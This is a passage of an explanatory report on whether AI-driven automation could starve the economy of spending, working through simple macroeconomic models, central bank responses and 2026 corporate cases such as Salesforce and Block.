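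It is less clear that wages would recover with AI as they did in Allen's model, where more machines needed more workers to run them. If new data centres need few staff and the AI they run does the work, owners could keep investing for a long time without raising the demand for labour. Wages might not recover quickly in any case. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that Allen believes a similar pause in wage growth began in Britain and the United States in the early 1970s.

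### How far output could fall

Imas turned the parable of the fish and coconuts into a model in which owners' savings finance nothing. Firms produce only what households buy, and households buy a baseline amount that does not depend on their income, plus a fraction of what they earn. The fraction is the average of workers' and owners' propensities to consume, weighted by each group's share of income:

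output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average propensity to consume)

Imas starts with a labour share of 60 percent and assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they receive, while owners spend 20 cents. At that baseline, consumption is $62 of every $100 of income, and the other $38 is not spent.

- Average propensity: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62
- Output: 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100

Then AI cuts the labour share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. Lower prices raise baseline consumption to only 40, because people already have nearly all they want.

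- Average propensity: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235
- Output: 40 ÷ 0.765 ≈ 52

Output nearly halves even though firms could produce far more than before. Imas argues that the labour share would have to collapse for this to happen, depending on how strongly people respond to lower prices. The result is very sensitive to that response. The next table uses the same formula to find the labour share below which output falls.

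| Baseline consumption after prices fall | Output falls if the labour share drops below |
|---|---|
| 38 (no change) | 60% |
| 40 (Imas's example) | 57% |
| 47.5 | 46% |
| 57 | 33% |
| 76 | 6% |
| 80 or more | never |

With Imas's figure of 40, a drop of three percentage points in the labour share is enough to shrink the economy. At the memo's labour share of 46 percent, baseline consumption has to rise by a quarter to keep output steady. If cheaper goods and new ones doubled baseline consumption, as Cowen's argument suggests they might, almost any fall in the labour share would leave the economy at least as large. The model also leaves out the government benefits, borrowing and capital gains that have kept Americans spending while their labour share has fallen.

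The largest omission is investment, which Imas adds in a second version. In that version, the economy has three dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and firms initially invest 15 percent of output. Baseline consumption must then be 23 for total consumption of 85 and investment of 15 to add up to an output of 100 again.

After the labour share falls to 5 percent, households would consume only 46.5 of an output of 100 (23 plus 0.235 × 100). Firms would have to invest the other 53.5. Imas thinks this unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear, and it is about fifteen times the share of GDP that Van Nieuwerburgh expects the AI boom to take. If firms go on investing 15 percent of whatever they sell, output settles much lower:

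output = 23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) ≈ 37

Including investment makes the fall worse, from 52 to 37, because firms that sell less also buy fewer machines. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the second leaves out the boost households get from lower prices. The result also depends on interest rates not being able to fall far enough to make firms invest more, a condition covered in the next section.

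A smaller fall in the labour share would be much easier to absorb. If the share fell from 60 to 50 percent in this version, consumption at full output would be 78, and firms would need to invest 22 instead of 15. That would be a historic but conceivable investment boom. If workers and owners spent more similar shares of their income, investment of 18 would be enough.

This is one reason Imas expects weak demand to slow growth rather than reverse it. Even people who expect AI to advance quickly assume the change will be gradual, and Imas thinks humans will keep an advantage in work that requires physical presence, personal trust or human legal judgement. Long before output fell, political pressure would probably bring more social insurance, shorter working weeks or a public fund that pays dividends to citizens.

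Albrecht offers a further reason to doubt a labour share of 5 percent. If AI were a hundred times better than people at coding and ten times better at caring for patients, using AI for care would mean giving up ten times as much coding as using people for the same care. People would therefore remain the cheaper choice for care. This principle, called comparative advantage, ensures that people have useful work as long as AI's capacity is limited. It does not guarantee good pay, however, and Albrecht accepts that wages in such jobs may fall. Demand in Imas's model depends on workers' share of income, which could shrink even if everyone had a job.

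### When low wages starve investment

In *Robots Are Us*, as Imas describes it, people save too little, whereas in the models so far owners save too much. Seth Benzell and colleagues imagine an economy with two products. Machines and computer code make "corn", while only people can supply "prayers", which stand for personal services such as therapy and coaching. People work when they are young and save part of their wages to live on in old age. Those savings are the only source of new capital.

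Code wears out or goes out of date, so programmers always have work replacing it. If an improvement makes code last longer, programmers earn more at first because their code stays useful, and the economy booms. But old code piles up and reduces demand for new code. Imas notes that once the chess program Junior could easily beat every human player, nobody had a reason to pay for better chess code. Programmers move into personal services, where they push down everyone's pay. Young people with lower wages save less, so the stock of machines shrinks and wages fall again.

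In one simulation, young people save little, and the share of old code that remains useful rises from zero to 70 percent. National income first grows by 7.8 percent and then drops to 4.2 percent below where it started. Capital falls by 65 percent and wages by 25 percent. The improvement benefits the generation alive at the time and hurts later ones. With a much higher saving rate, the same improvement leaves people permanently better off.

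The outcome therefore depends on who saves. Benzell and colleagues assume that young workers save and that older people, who own the capital, consume it. In Allen's account of Britain, the owners saved, and their profits paid for the machines. The American surveys found that people with high lifetime incomes save more. This is closer to Allen's assumption, and it makes a shortage of capital less likely than a shortage of spending. Each period in the Benzell model also lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments and pension funds would have plenty of time to raise saving.

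Interest rates would help distinguish too much saving, which pushes them down, from a shortage of capital, which pushes them up. In Furman's simulation, the AI boom has raised the Federal Reserve's interest rate by about 0.35 percentage points. While firms are still building, their demand for funds outweighs any extra saving by owners.

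## Whether central banks can make up for lost spending

In the Citrini example, a company's switch to AI left $9 million unspent, and somebody had to borrow and spend it to keep total spending from falling. Central banks can influence how much people want to borrow by setting a short-term interest rate, which the rates on mortgages, business loans and bonds tend to follow.

### How lower interest rates raise spending

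Suppose a bakery could buy a $100,000 oven that would add $5,000 a year to its profits after wear and tear. If the bakery borrows at 6 percent, it pays $6,000 a year in interest and the oven loses money. At 4 percent it pays $4,000, so it buys the oven, and the people who build it earn wages they can spend. Lower rates also make mortgages and car loans cheaper and reduce the return on saving. Share prices tend to rise too, because investors pay more for future profits when bonds yield less.

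Borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the stated (nominal) rate minus the inflation they expect. If a loan costs 4 percent a year and borrowers expect prices to rise by 3 percent, the real rate is about 1 percent. When the real rate is above the natural interest rate, total spending is too low to employ everyone who wants work. When it is below the natural rate, firms cannot meet demand and raise their prices faster.

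If automation moves income to people who save more of it, the natural rate of interest falls and the central bank has to lower its policy rate to match. But nobody can observe the natural rate. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026) that the Fed directly sees only economic activity and "can only infer" what is happening to supply.

### The slump when the real rate stays the same

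Fornaro and Wolf first examine a central bank that keeps the real interest rate fixed while AI spreads. In their model, wages adjust slowly, so when firms need fewer workers, people lose their jobs before pay falls far enough to make hiring them worthwhile.

Workers receive the share 1 − J of output, where J is again the share of tasks that machines do, and they spend all of it. Owners buy everything that workers don't, as consumer goods or new machines:

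output = (1 − J) × output + owners' spending

Subtracting the workers' part from both sides gives

output = owners' spending ÷ J

If output is 100 and the capital share, J, is 40 percent, owners receive 40 and spend it all. If AI then raised J to 43 percent and output stayed at 100, owners would receive 43 but spend only about 5 cents of each additional dollar on consumption. With investment unchanged, goods worth nearly 3 would go unsold. Firms therefore cut production to 40 ÷ 0.43 = 93, where owners' income is back to 40. The new level of output is the old one multiplied by the ratio of the old capital share to the new one, so output falls by 7 percent.

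The result is the same when firms can choose how much to invest. Automation makes them want more machines, but weak sales make them want fewer, and in this model the two effects cancel out exactly.

The table compares this slump with an economy in which the central bank keeps everyone employed. The figures show where each economy ends up, calculated with Fornaro and Wolf's equations and values.

| | Before AI | Real rate held fixed | Everyone employed |
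|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Hours worked | 100 | 87 | 100 |

In the slump, workers' income falls by 12 percent, mostly because they work fewer hours. Owners' income doesn't change, because they receive a larger share of a smaller output.

The 10 percent rise in potential output is an assumption that Fornaro and Wolf chose as a compromise between Daron Acemoglu's estimate, that AI will add about 1 percent to output over a decade, and much more optimistic ones. The rise requires firms to build about 23 percent more machines. Without them, the same automation raises potential output by less than 1 percent. In a slump, firms that expect weak sales don't build the machines, so the economy loses most of AI's benefits as well as jobs.

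The size of the slump doesn't depend on how productive AI is. If the real rate stays fixed and J rises to 43 percent, output falls by 7 percent whether AI could have made the economy 1 percent or 30 percent richer.

### The paradox of productivity

Fornaro and Wolf call the economy-wide demand externality the "paradox of productivity" because firms that automate to sell more can all end up selling less.

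Suppose a firm can do a task 5 percent more cheaply with machines than with workers, and competition makes it pass on the saving. If it were the only firm to automate, it would sell about 5 percent more. But if total output falls by 7 percent, it sells about 2 percent less than before AI. Firms that did not automate sell at least 7 percent less.

The paradox is weaker when AI cuts costs more. Automating firms sell fewer units only if machines cut the cost of a task by less than about 7 percent. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, machines cut it by 23 percent, so automating firms sell about 21 percent more units despite the slump. Their revenue still falls by 7 percent because the drop in prices outweighs the extra units sold.

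### The boom when the central bank responds

In the second simulation, the central bank sets the interest rate at whatever level keeps everyone employed. The share of tasks that machines do again rises to 43 percent, closing half the remaining gap each year.

Output now rises gradually to 110. At first, investment drives the growth as firms build machines for the newly automated tasks, and consumption falls. Workers consume about 2 percent less in the first year because their share of income drops before there are enough machines to raise output much. As firms add machines, output grows enough to outweigh workers' smaller share, and they end up consuming about 4.5 percent more than before AI.

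The natural interest rate, which keeps everyone employed without raising inflation, first rises as AI spreads because firms want to borrow for new machines. It falls below its starting point only when this investment slows, so a central bank that cut rates as soon as AI began to spread would raise inflation.

### Why prices may rise first

Before Warsh became Fed chairman, he argued that AI would hold down inflation by making firms more productive. Fornaro and Wolf find that this leaves out part of the effect, because automation also reduces the number of tasks that need workers. Firms will then employ everyone only if real wages are lower. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so real wages fall mainly through higher prices.

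In the simulation, real wages have to fall by about 2.2 percent in the first year. Money wages stay flat when everyone has work, so prices rise by 2.2 percent instead of holding steady. As firms build machines and each worker produces more, real wages recover and inflation settles slightly below its target.

A central bank that refused to let prices rise would have to raise interest rates and put people out of work. Under the model's wage equation, employment would be about 4 percent lower in the first year. The central bank would then face fast productivity growth, pressure on prices and a weak job market at once, and neither raising nor lowering interest rates would solve all three.

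This result depends on machines being only somewhat cheaper than workers and on automation arriving before firms have built enough machines. In the simulation, workers cost about 1.3 times as much as machines at the newly automated tasks, far less than the 5.5 times needed to raise wages in the earlier example with a fixed stock of machines. The simulation has no other source of wage growth. In an economy where pay normally rises every year, part of the adjustment could come from smaller raises, with less inflation.

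### The lowest rate a central bank can reach

After the building boom, the natural rate in the simulation falls from 5.5 percent to about 4.7. This may be a bigger problem than it looks, because these figures are the return on owners' capital, such as machines. Central banks influence the rate on safe bonds, which is lower because people accept a smaller return on assets that are easy to sell.

In another simulation, Fornaro and Wolf therefore set the return on bonds 5 percentage points lower, so that it starts at about 0.5 percent. The same automation then pushes the natural rate for bonds below zero. If the central bank cannot cut its interest rate below zero, spending stays too low, people lose their jobs and firms invest less, which reduces potential output. Economists call this a liquidity trap.

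For simplicity, Fornaro and Wolf assume that the real interest rate cannot fall below zero. In practice the limit applies to the nominal rate, because savers can hold cash instead of paying a bank to keep their money, though some central banks have set rates slightly below zero. If people expect 2 percent inflation, a nominal rate of zero is a real rate of −2 percent. The central bank could then match a natural rate slightly below zero, and the trap in the simulation would disappear.

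A shift in income as large as the Citrini memo's ten percentage points could still leave the central bank with no room to fight an ordinary recession as well. If J rises from 40 to 50 percent in Fornaro and Wolf's equations, and machines are as much cheaper at the extra tasks as at the others, the natural rate falls by between 2 and 2.5 percentage points. Starting from 0.5 percent, it would end close to −2 percent.

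A central bank that cannot cut short-term rates any further can still buy bonds to push down long-term rates, or promise to keep short-term rates low for years. Warsh accepts such measures in a genuine crisis but says the Fed should otherwise use them sparingly, "if at all". Fornaro and Wolf recommend adding employment subsidies, which would lower firms' costs and raise workers' incomes.

### How much the assumptions matter

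The 7 percent slump requires workers to spend every dollar and owners to spend almost none of what they gain. Suppose instead that workers spend 70 cents of each additional dollar and owners 40, the narrower gap used earlier, and that investment does not change. With output at 100, the other 42 of spending doesn't depend on income. After the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent, output is

42 ÷ (1 − 0.57 × 0.70 − 0.43 × 0.40) ≈ 98

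Output then falls by about 2 percent instead of 7, and the central bank can make up for it with a much smaller interest rate cut. Fornaro and Wolf also assume that owners spend 1 cent a year of each extra dollar of wealth, while the American estimates for shares were between 2 and 3 cents. Both comparisons suggest that the model overstates the loss of demand.

The model also leaves out foreign trade, government spending and workers' savings, and in it AI only automates tasks, a view of AI that Fornaro and Wolf describe as pessimistic. If AI also speeds up scientific discovery and makes the economy grow faster for many years, firms have more reason to invest and owners have more reason to spend. Demand could then rise even without help from the central bank. Fornaro and Wolf offer the numbers as an illustration and say a careful estimate would need a much richer model.

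### Is a demand shortfall only a policy failure?

One response to the Citrini memo is that a central bank would never allow the memo's scenario. If spending fell short, the bank would cut interest rates until it recovered, so a lasting shortfall could only be a policy mistake. Fornaro and Wolf's model largely supports this, since everyone has work whenever the bank can reach the natural rate and is willing to accept some inflation. In Imas's shrinking economy, however, no interest rate could restore spending.

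The argument that central banks can make up for lost spending is weaker when controlling inflation and supporting employment require opposite policies. A central bank that has promised 2 percent inflation may allow a slump to keep that promise. *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview with the University of Virginia economist, covers why inflation targeting may fall short when productivity rises quickly. It also discusses *Less Than Zero*, in which George Selgin argues that central banks should let prices fall as productivity rises instead of holding inflation steady.

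Fornaro and Wolf's simulation suggests a similar rule with a different result. In it, the policy that keeps everyone employed also keeps money wages steady. Prices would rise while automation pushed real wages down, then fall once productivity raised them. But households already struggling with the cost of living would face higher prices with no rise in pay.

Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, doubts that monetary policy can reduce unemployment caused by AI. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026), she said that in a productivity boom, higher unemployment may not mean that the economy has spare capacity. Lower rates might then raise inflation without bringing the jobs back. A firm with more orders does not rehire its former programmers if software can do the work. Cook thinks education and workforce policies may be better suited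 to the problem.

Cook describes growth without jobs, whereas lower interest rates are a remedy for weak demand. A central bank might struggle to tell the two problems apart in time, because unemployment rises in both. Inflation is the better guide, since weak spending should pull it down, but automation, oil prices and tariffs can all push it up at the same time.

Even a well-timed cut might not do much. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Impotence of Being Kevin Warsh* argues that interest rates are losing their power over an economy that AI is reshaping. The data centre boom is some evidence for this. Cook notes that investment has soared even though interest rates are higher than they usually were over the past 20 years. Firms that expect enormous profits from AI care little about an extra percentage point of interest. But a cut works mainly through homebuyers and ordinary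 businesses, and they may still respond to interest rates.

A rate cut also works by encouraging people to borrow. That debt can reduce spending later, as the example of indebted families showed, so the central bank may need to cut again. Even if cuts made up for the lost spending, workers would have a smaller share of income. In the boom shown in the table, they receive 57 percent of output instead of 60, although they are better off than before.

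### American interest rates and inflation in late 2026

In late 2026 the Federal Reserve is worried about too much spending rather than too little. Its target is 2 percent inflation. Consumer prices rose by an estimated 4 percent in the year to October, up from 3.7 percent in September, according to *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (Rugaber, 2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter, mostly because of consumer spending.

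The Fed raised its interest rate in September for the first time in three years (CBS News, *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high*, 2026). In October it left the rate between 3.75 and 4 percent. Two of the twelve voting officials, including Cook, wanted another rise (Rainey, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*, 2026). Forecasters expected an increase to about 4.1 percent on 9 December (Inquisitr, *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%*, 2026).

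The job market gives a less clear signal. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report strong, arguing that firms cannot add many jobs when most people who want one already have one. But low unemployment could also hide people who have given up looking for work, and Cook has warned that AI might cause this.

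Some of this resembles the first phase of Fornaro and Wolf's boom. Productivity is growing quickly, and hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics' broader measure of hourly pay, which includes benefits, had risen slightly faster than prices in the year to the third quarter.) But the inflation has more direct explanations. The war in Iran has raised oil prices, and tariffs have made imports more expensive.

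AI is adding to inflation mainly through the building of data centres. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that several Fed officials blame this construction for higher prices of computer chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. Lorie Logan, the president of the Dallas Fed, sees a wider problem, because doctors' visits, childcare and restaurant meals are also getting more expensive, though chip prices and tariffs barely affect them (Rugaber, 2026, *As higher prices seep into broader economy, Fed officials consider faster hikes*).

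### What Fed officials expect from AI

In November, Warsh said that Fed staff had begun to work out scenarios for AI (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). In the best one, workers and owners share the gains, and the country stays close to full employment. In another, widespread automation raises unemployment. In a third, AI's profits disappoint investors, share prices fall and the economy slows. Warsh called them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". According to Rugaber, Warsh had until then mostly stressed that AI would let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which might allow lower interest rates.

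Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said AI could instead raise interest rates, even if inflation fell. If AI permanently speeds up productivity growth, he expects firms to want to invest more and to compete for funds. The Chicago Fed reports that US business productivity has grown by about 2.5 percent a year since the pandemic's swings ended, compared with 1.1 percent before the pandemic, though nobody knows how much of the faster growth is due to AI.

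Cook expects AI's effect on the neutral rate, Cook's term for the natural interest rate, to change over time. Investment in data centres may have raised the rate above its pre-pandemic level, but it could fall again once the productivity gains arrive, or if well-off consumers receive a larger share of income. The rate follows the same path in Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, where it falls because the productivity gain happens once and the shift in income is permanent. In Jefferson's case the gains keep coming, so firms keep borrowing to invest. If Jefferson is right, the Fed would have plenty of room to cut rates in a slump. If income shifts towards well-off consumers, as Cook says it could, the Fed would have the least room just when workers' lost spending began to matter.

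## Whether established companies can keep selling and hiring

Central banks can influence total spending, but companies decide how many people to employ. One objection to the argument that automation destroys demand is that established companies will use AI to sell more and keep hiring, even if weaker rivals fail.

### The advantage of having customers

When AI makes products cheaper to develop, finding customers becomes a larger share of the total cost. Suppose a payroll program costs $10 million to develop, and a newcomer and an established company each want to sell theirs to 100,000 businesses. The newcomer spends $200 to win each customer. The established company spends only $20 because it already sells these businesses other software. The newcomer's total cost is $30 million, 2.5 times the established company's $12 million. If AI cuts the development cost to $1 million, the newcomer's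 total cost is $21 million, seven times the established company's $3 million.

Block, the American payments company behind Cash App and Square, makes a similar case in its *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). It expects trust, judgement and knowledge of customers to become scarce once anyone can produce software. Millions of sellers run their businesses on Square, tens of millions of people manage their money on Cash App, and Block uses its records of both to decide whom to lend to. It also has its own chartered bank, which newcomers could not set up with software alone because they would need a banking licence.

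Established companies can also buy what they lack. In 2026 Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, agreed to pay nearly $12 billion in total for Fin and Cresta, which automate customer service, and Braze, which automates marketing. In its latest annual report, Salesforce puts selling more products to existing customers first among its growth priorities.

A company with these strengths could add products, take over the customers of failing rivals and hire some of their staff. It may also have more reason than a small firm to limit layoffs, because more of the sales lost through layoffs would be its own. Even in Citrini Research's fictional scenario, companies threatened by AI adopt it faster than anyone else, whereas Kodak and Blockbuster resisted new technology and lost their markets.

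The advantage shrinks if AI also makes customers easier to find. If people let AI assistants compare every supplier, the newcomer might spend $20 per customer too, and the established company would lose its advantage. Newcomers do not seem discouraged so far. Citadel Securities points to a rapid rise in applications to start American businesses, although a business can apply without ever finding customers or hiring anyone.

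### A larger share of a smaller market

A company can grow and hire while its industry loses jobs. Suppose an industry sells $100 million a year and employs 1,000 people. Its largest company has $30 million of those sales and 300 of those workers. Layoffs elsewhere in the economy then reduce the industry's sales to $90 million. The largest company still raises its sales to $40 million, and because AI lets each of its workers sell 20 percent more, it needs 333 people and hires 33. Its rivals' sales fall from $70 million to $50 million, and they cut 200 of their 700 jobs. The industry loses 167 jobs overall.

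Buying another company also raises revenue without creating new sales, because the acquired company's customers were already paying for its products. Salesforce's revenue in the three months to October 2026 was $11.63 billion, 13 percent more than a year earlier, according to Wheatley's *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026). Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) reported that $470 million of that came from the data company Informatica, which Salesforce had bought in the meantime. Excluding Informatica, revenue grew by about 8 percent.

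AI can increase a company's sales. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran randomised experiments involving millions of users and products at a large cross-border online retailer. The effect on sales ranged from undetectable to a 16.3 percent increase, depending on the task and how well the retailer had handled it before. The four uses that raised sales were together worth about $5 a year per customer.

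Randomisation shows that AI caused the extra sales, but not where customers found the money. A shopper who spends $5 more at the retailer on an unchanged income either buys $5 less elsewhere or saves $5 less, and only saving less adds to total spending. The experiments also measured sales rather than jobs, so they cannot show whether the retailer needed more staff to fill the orders.

Companies that started using AI early may be pulling ahead. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examines ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that employers buy for their staff, and finds that adoption is broad but uneven. About half the growth in use, measured by the amount of text processed, came from firms that already had it. But heavy use is not evidence of higher sales, and it could lead to either hiring or layoffs.

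The idea that large companies will hold back from layoffs depends on their workers also being their customers. Salesforce sells to businesses, so a support agent it dismisses was probably never a customer, and it would lose almost none of that person's spending even if it had no competitors. A supermarket chain would lose more, but not much. If workers spend 10 percent of their wages on groceries and the chain has 30 percent of the local market, it loses 3 cents of sales for every dollar of lost wages. A company with few rivals can also keep its prices up and take what it saves as profit instead of passing it on to customers.

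### Suppliers that charge per user

Some companies can lose sales when other firms lay off staff, even if consumers spend as much as before. The Citrini memo gives a fictional example set in October 2026. ServiceNow, a real company that sells software for automating office work, charges clients for each employee who uses its software, so a client that cuts 15 percent of its staff cancels 15 percent of its licences. ServiceNow reports that growth in new contracts has slowed from 23 to 14 percent, then dismisses 15 percent of its own workforce and spends the savings on AI.

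A supplier that lost 15 percent of its licences would have to charge nearly 18 percent more for each remaining one to keep the same revenue (1 ÷ 0.85). Raising prices is difficult when clients can threaten to build the software themselves with AI. One client in the memo uses that threat to get a 30 percent discount.

Salesforce also sells per-user licences, and its results for late 2026 do not resemble the memo's scenario. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, described these licences to analysts as "durable". Salesforce forecast that growth would slow to 8 to 10 percent in the next quarter, and its shares fell more than 10 percent. But at least part of the slowdown comes from its purchase of Informatica, which closed during the same quarter a year earlier and so adds less to growth.

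Long contracts could be hiding some of the damage. Benioff said Salesforce had lengthened its contracts with customers of every kind. If clients cut 15 percent of their staff but only a third of their three-year contracts come up for renewal each year, the supplier loses only 5 percent of its licence revenue in the first year. Trouble should appear sooner in contracted revenue that Salesforce has not yet earned. Salesforce expected the part due within a year to grow by 9 percent, while analysts had hoped for 11.

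A supplier can also charge for the work its AI does rather than for each user. Suppose a client pays $150 a month for each of its 1,000 support workers to use the software. If the supplier's AI replaces 400 of them, the supplier loses $60,000 a month in user fees. But if each worker cost the client $5,000 a month, the client saves $2 million a month, and the supplier can recover its loss by charging 3 percent of that saving for the AI.

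Salesforce already sells AI that answers customers' questions, and its purchases of Fin and Cresta expand that business. Benioff says clients are using its AI products much more. Salesforce's revenue could therefore grow even as its clients employ fewer people, but that growth would not help the workers they dismiss.

### Salesforce's own staff

Salesforce has replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI, according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Chief executive Marc Benioff has also kept the number of software engineers at about 15,000 because AI makes them more productive, ITPro reports. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company, quotes him as saying that Salesforce had hired over 20 percent more account executives. These salespeople explain the AI products to customers and help install them.

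A 20 percent increase in account executives would make up for the 4,000 lost support jobs only if Salesforce started with about 20,000 account executives. Even then, support workers would not necessarily get jobs selling software to large companies.

Keeping the number of engineers flat also means fewer jobs, though nobody is dismissed. If Salesforce had hired engineers in line with its revenue growth of 8 percent, it would have added about 1,200 in a year. Young graduates would probably have filled some of those positions. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted Benioff as saying that engineering had been mostly flat for a couple of years and that new coding agents had brought even more dramatic gains. But Benioff sells AI to other companies, so he has a reason to credit it for decisions that might have had other causes.

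Salesforce continued to cut jobs on a small scale. In August, IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026) reported that 133 people in San Francisco, Seattle and Bellevue would lose their jobs in October.

### Block after cutting 4,000 jobs

In February 2026 Block announced that it would cut about 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the decision to AI. Block's shares rose almost 20 percent. The table shows the company's results before and after the announcement. Gross profit is revenue minus direct costs, and the margin is adjusted operating profit as a share of gross profit. Adjusted operating profit leaves out one-time costs such as severance pay.

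| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth over a year | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $2.66 billion | 18% | 18% |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.87 billion | 24% | 20% |
| First, 2026 | $2.91 billion | 27% | 25% |
| Second, 2026 | $3.17 billion | 25% | 27% |
| Third, 2026 | $3.23 billion | 22% | 29% |

The layoffs did not visibly hurt sales, but growth had already sped up before Dorsey announced them. Restructuring cost about $495 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), and Block made an unadjusted operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter.

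Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, denied that the cuts simply corrected earlier over-hiring. *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) reports her evidence that gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while Block grew to around 13,000 people. It then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block aimed for about $2 million in 2026. But dismissing people a company never needed also raises gross profit per employee, with or without AI. Dorsey admitted that Block had over-hired during the pandemic but said this only partly explained the cuts.

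Whatever the cause, Block is growing without adding jobs. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) reported that the company expected gross profit of $12.63 billion for 2026. At the 2025 figure of $1 million per employee, Block would need about 12,600 people to earn that, but job cuts left it with about 6,000.

Block has no fixed limit on hiring, and Ahuja expects it to recruit salespeople and AI engineers. By mid-March it had rehired about four of the 4,000 people it laid off, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). One of them said Block had blamed the dismissal on a clerical error. Block forecasts that gross profit will grow by 15 percent in 2027. If its headcount grew at that rate every year, it would return to 10,000 employees in three to four years, but headcount would keep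 pace with gross profit only if gross profit per employee stopped rising.

### Where Block's growth comes from

Much of Block's growth comes from lending to consumers. Its gross profit in the second quarter of 2026 was $629 million higher than a year earlier, and about three-fifths of the increase came from the part of the business that includes consumer loans. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) reports that new consumer loans rose 40 percent to $19 billion in the third quarter.

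Losses on loans and transactions rose faster, by 65.6 percent to $602 million. Ahuja says borrowers are repaying well and sees this as a sign that consumers are managing their finances. But Block also notes that customers are especially keen to use one of its pay-later products for groceries, petrol and utility bills. Such loans support spending now, but repayments reduce it later, as Mian and colleagues argue. If layoffs spread, some of Block's borrowers would lose the wages they need to repay it.

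Extra business contributed more to Block's rising profit than lower costs did. Adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was $443 million higher than a year earlier. Gross profit rose by about $570 million, but losses on loans and transactions, which Block subtracts after calculating gross profit, rose by about $240 million. Extra business therefore added about $330 million, so other costs must have fallen by about $110 million. Those costs would probably have risen without the layoffs, though, because the company was growing. Spending on product development fell by just 11 percent, perhaps because Block was spending more on AI tools or had cut other departments harder.

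Block passed little of the saving on to customers as lower prices. It reduced a fee on some bitcoin transactions, but it earned 1.65 cents on each dollar that customers spent through Cash App's cards and other payment services, up from 1.53 cents a year earlier. The rise may partly reflect more use of pay-later loans, which bring in more than ordinary card payments. Most of the gain went to profit. Block's owners probably spend less of each extra dollar than its former employees did.

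### Selling to richer customers

A company that loses low- and middle-income customers can try to replace them with richer ones. Suppose a car maker sells one car for $90,000 instead of three for $30,000 each. Its revenue stays the same, but if the expensive car takes twice as much labour to build as a cheap one, the company needs a third fewer workers.

Labour-intensive services would do better. A restaurant that replaces 500 customers paying $20 each with 100 paying $100 also keeps its revenue, and it may keep most of its staff, because diners at that price expect more cooks and waiters per diner. Whether shifting to richer customers preserves jobs therefore depends on how much of their spending goes to wages.

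Companies cannot all switch to selling to rich customers at once, because when income moves from workers to owners, the owners spend less of it than the workers would have. The first companies to switch may do well, but there are not enough sales to rich customers for the rest.

Many rich customers are well-paid office workers rather than owners, and AI may threaten their jobs first. Citrini Research estimates that office workers account for about 75 percent of Americans' discretionary spending, or spending on things they could do without. In the fictional crisis it describes, American Express suffers more than other card companies because its customers lose their salaries just as AI shopping assistants find ways around card fees. A company that had switched from selling groceries to selling luxury holidays to lawyers and programmers could therefore lose its customers sooner.

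## Whether essential services can hold up employment

Companies that sell essentials have less need to look for richer customers when wages fall, because families keep buying food, heating and medicine, and their children still go to school. Insurers and governments pay for much of health care and schooling, so demand for these services depends less on household income. Much of the work, such as bathing patients or teaching six-year-olds, is also hard to automate. Essential services might therefore keep a large part of the workforce employed, and the wages they pay would support other businesses.

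Albrecht used a version of this argument against the Citrini memo. Even if office workers held half of American jobs, as the memo claims, the other half includes health care, construction and government, which change far more slowly than software firms. A hospital can't replace its nurses in the middle of a budget year. Albrecht adds that an acquaintance in health care had recently described SharePoint, Microsoft's decades-old document-sharing software, as new technology.

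### Engel's law

In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel compared the budgets of Belgian families and concluded that poorer families devoted a larger share of their spending to food. Economists call this Engel's law. It implies that spending on food changes by a smaller percentage than income does, so its income elasticity is below 1. Rent and heating behave similarly, at least for a while, because people cannot quickly move to a smaller home.

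Engel's law explains why grocers lose little in a slump, but it also means they gain little when people get richer. Food takes a shrinking share of spending as a country gets richer, so it is an unlikely source of many new jobs. Health care is different, because rich countries tend to spend a larger share of their income on it than poor ones.

### Baumol's cost disease

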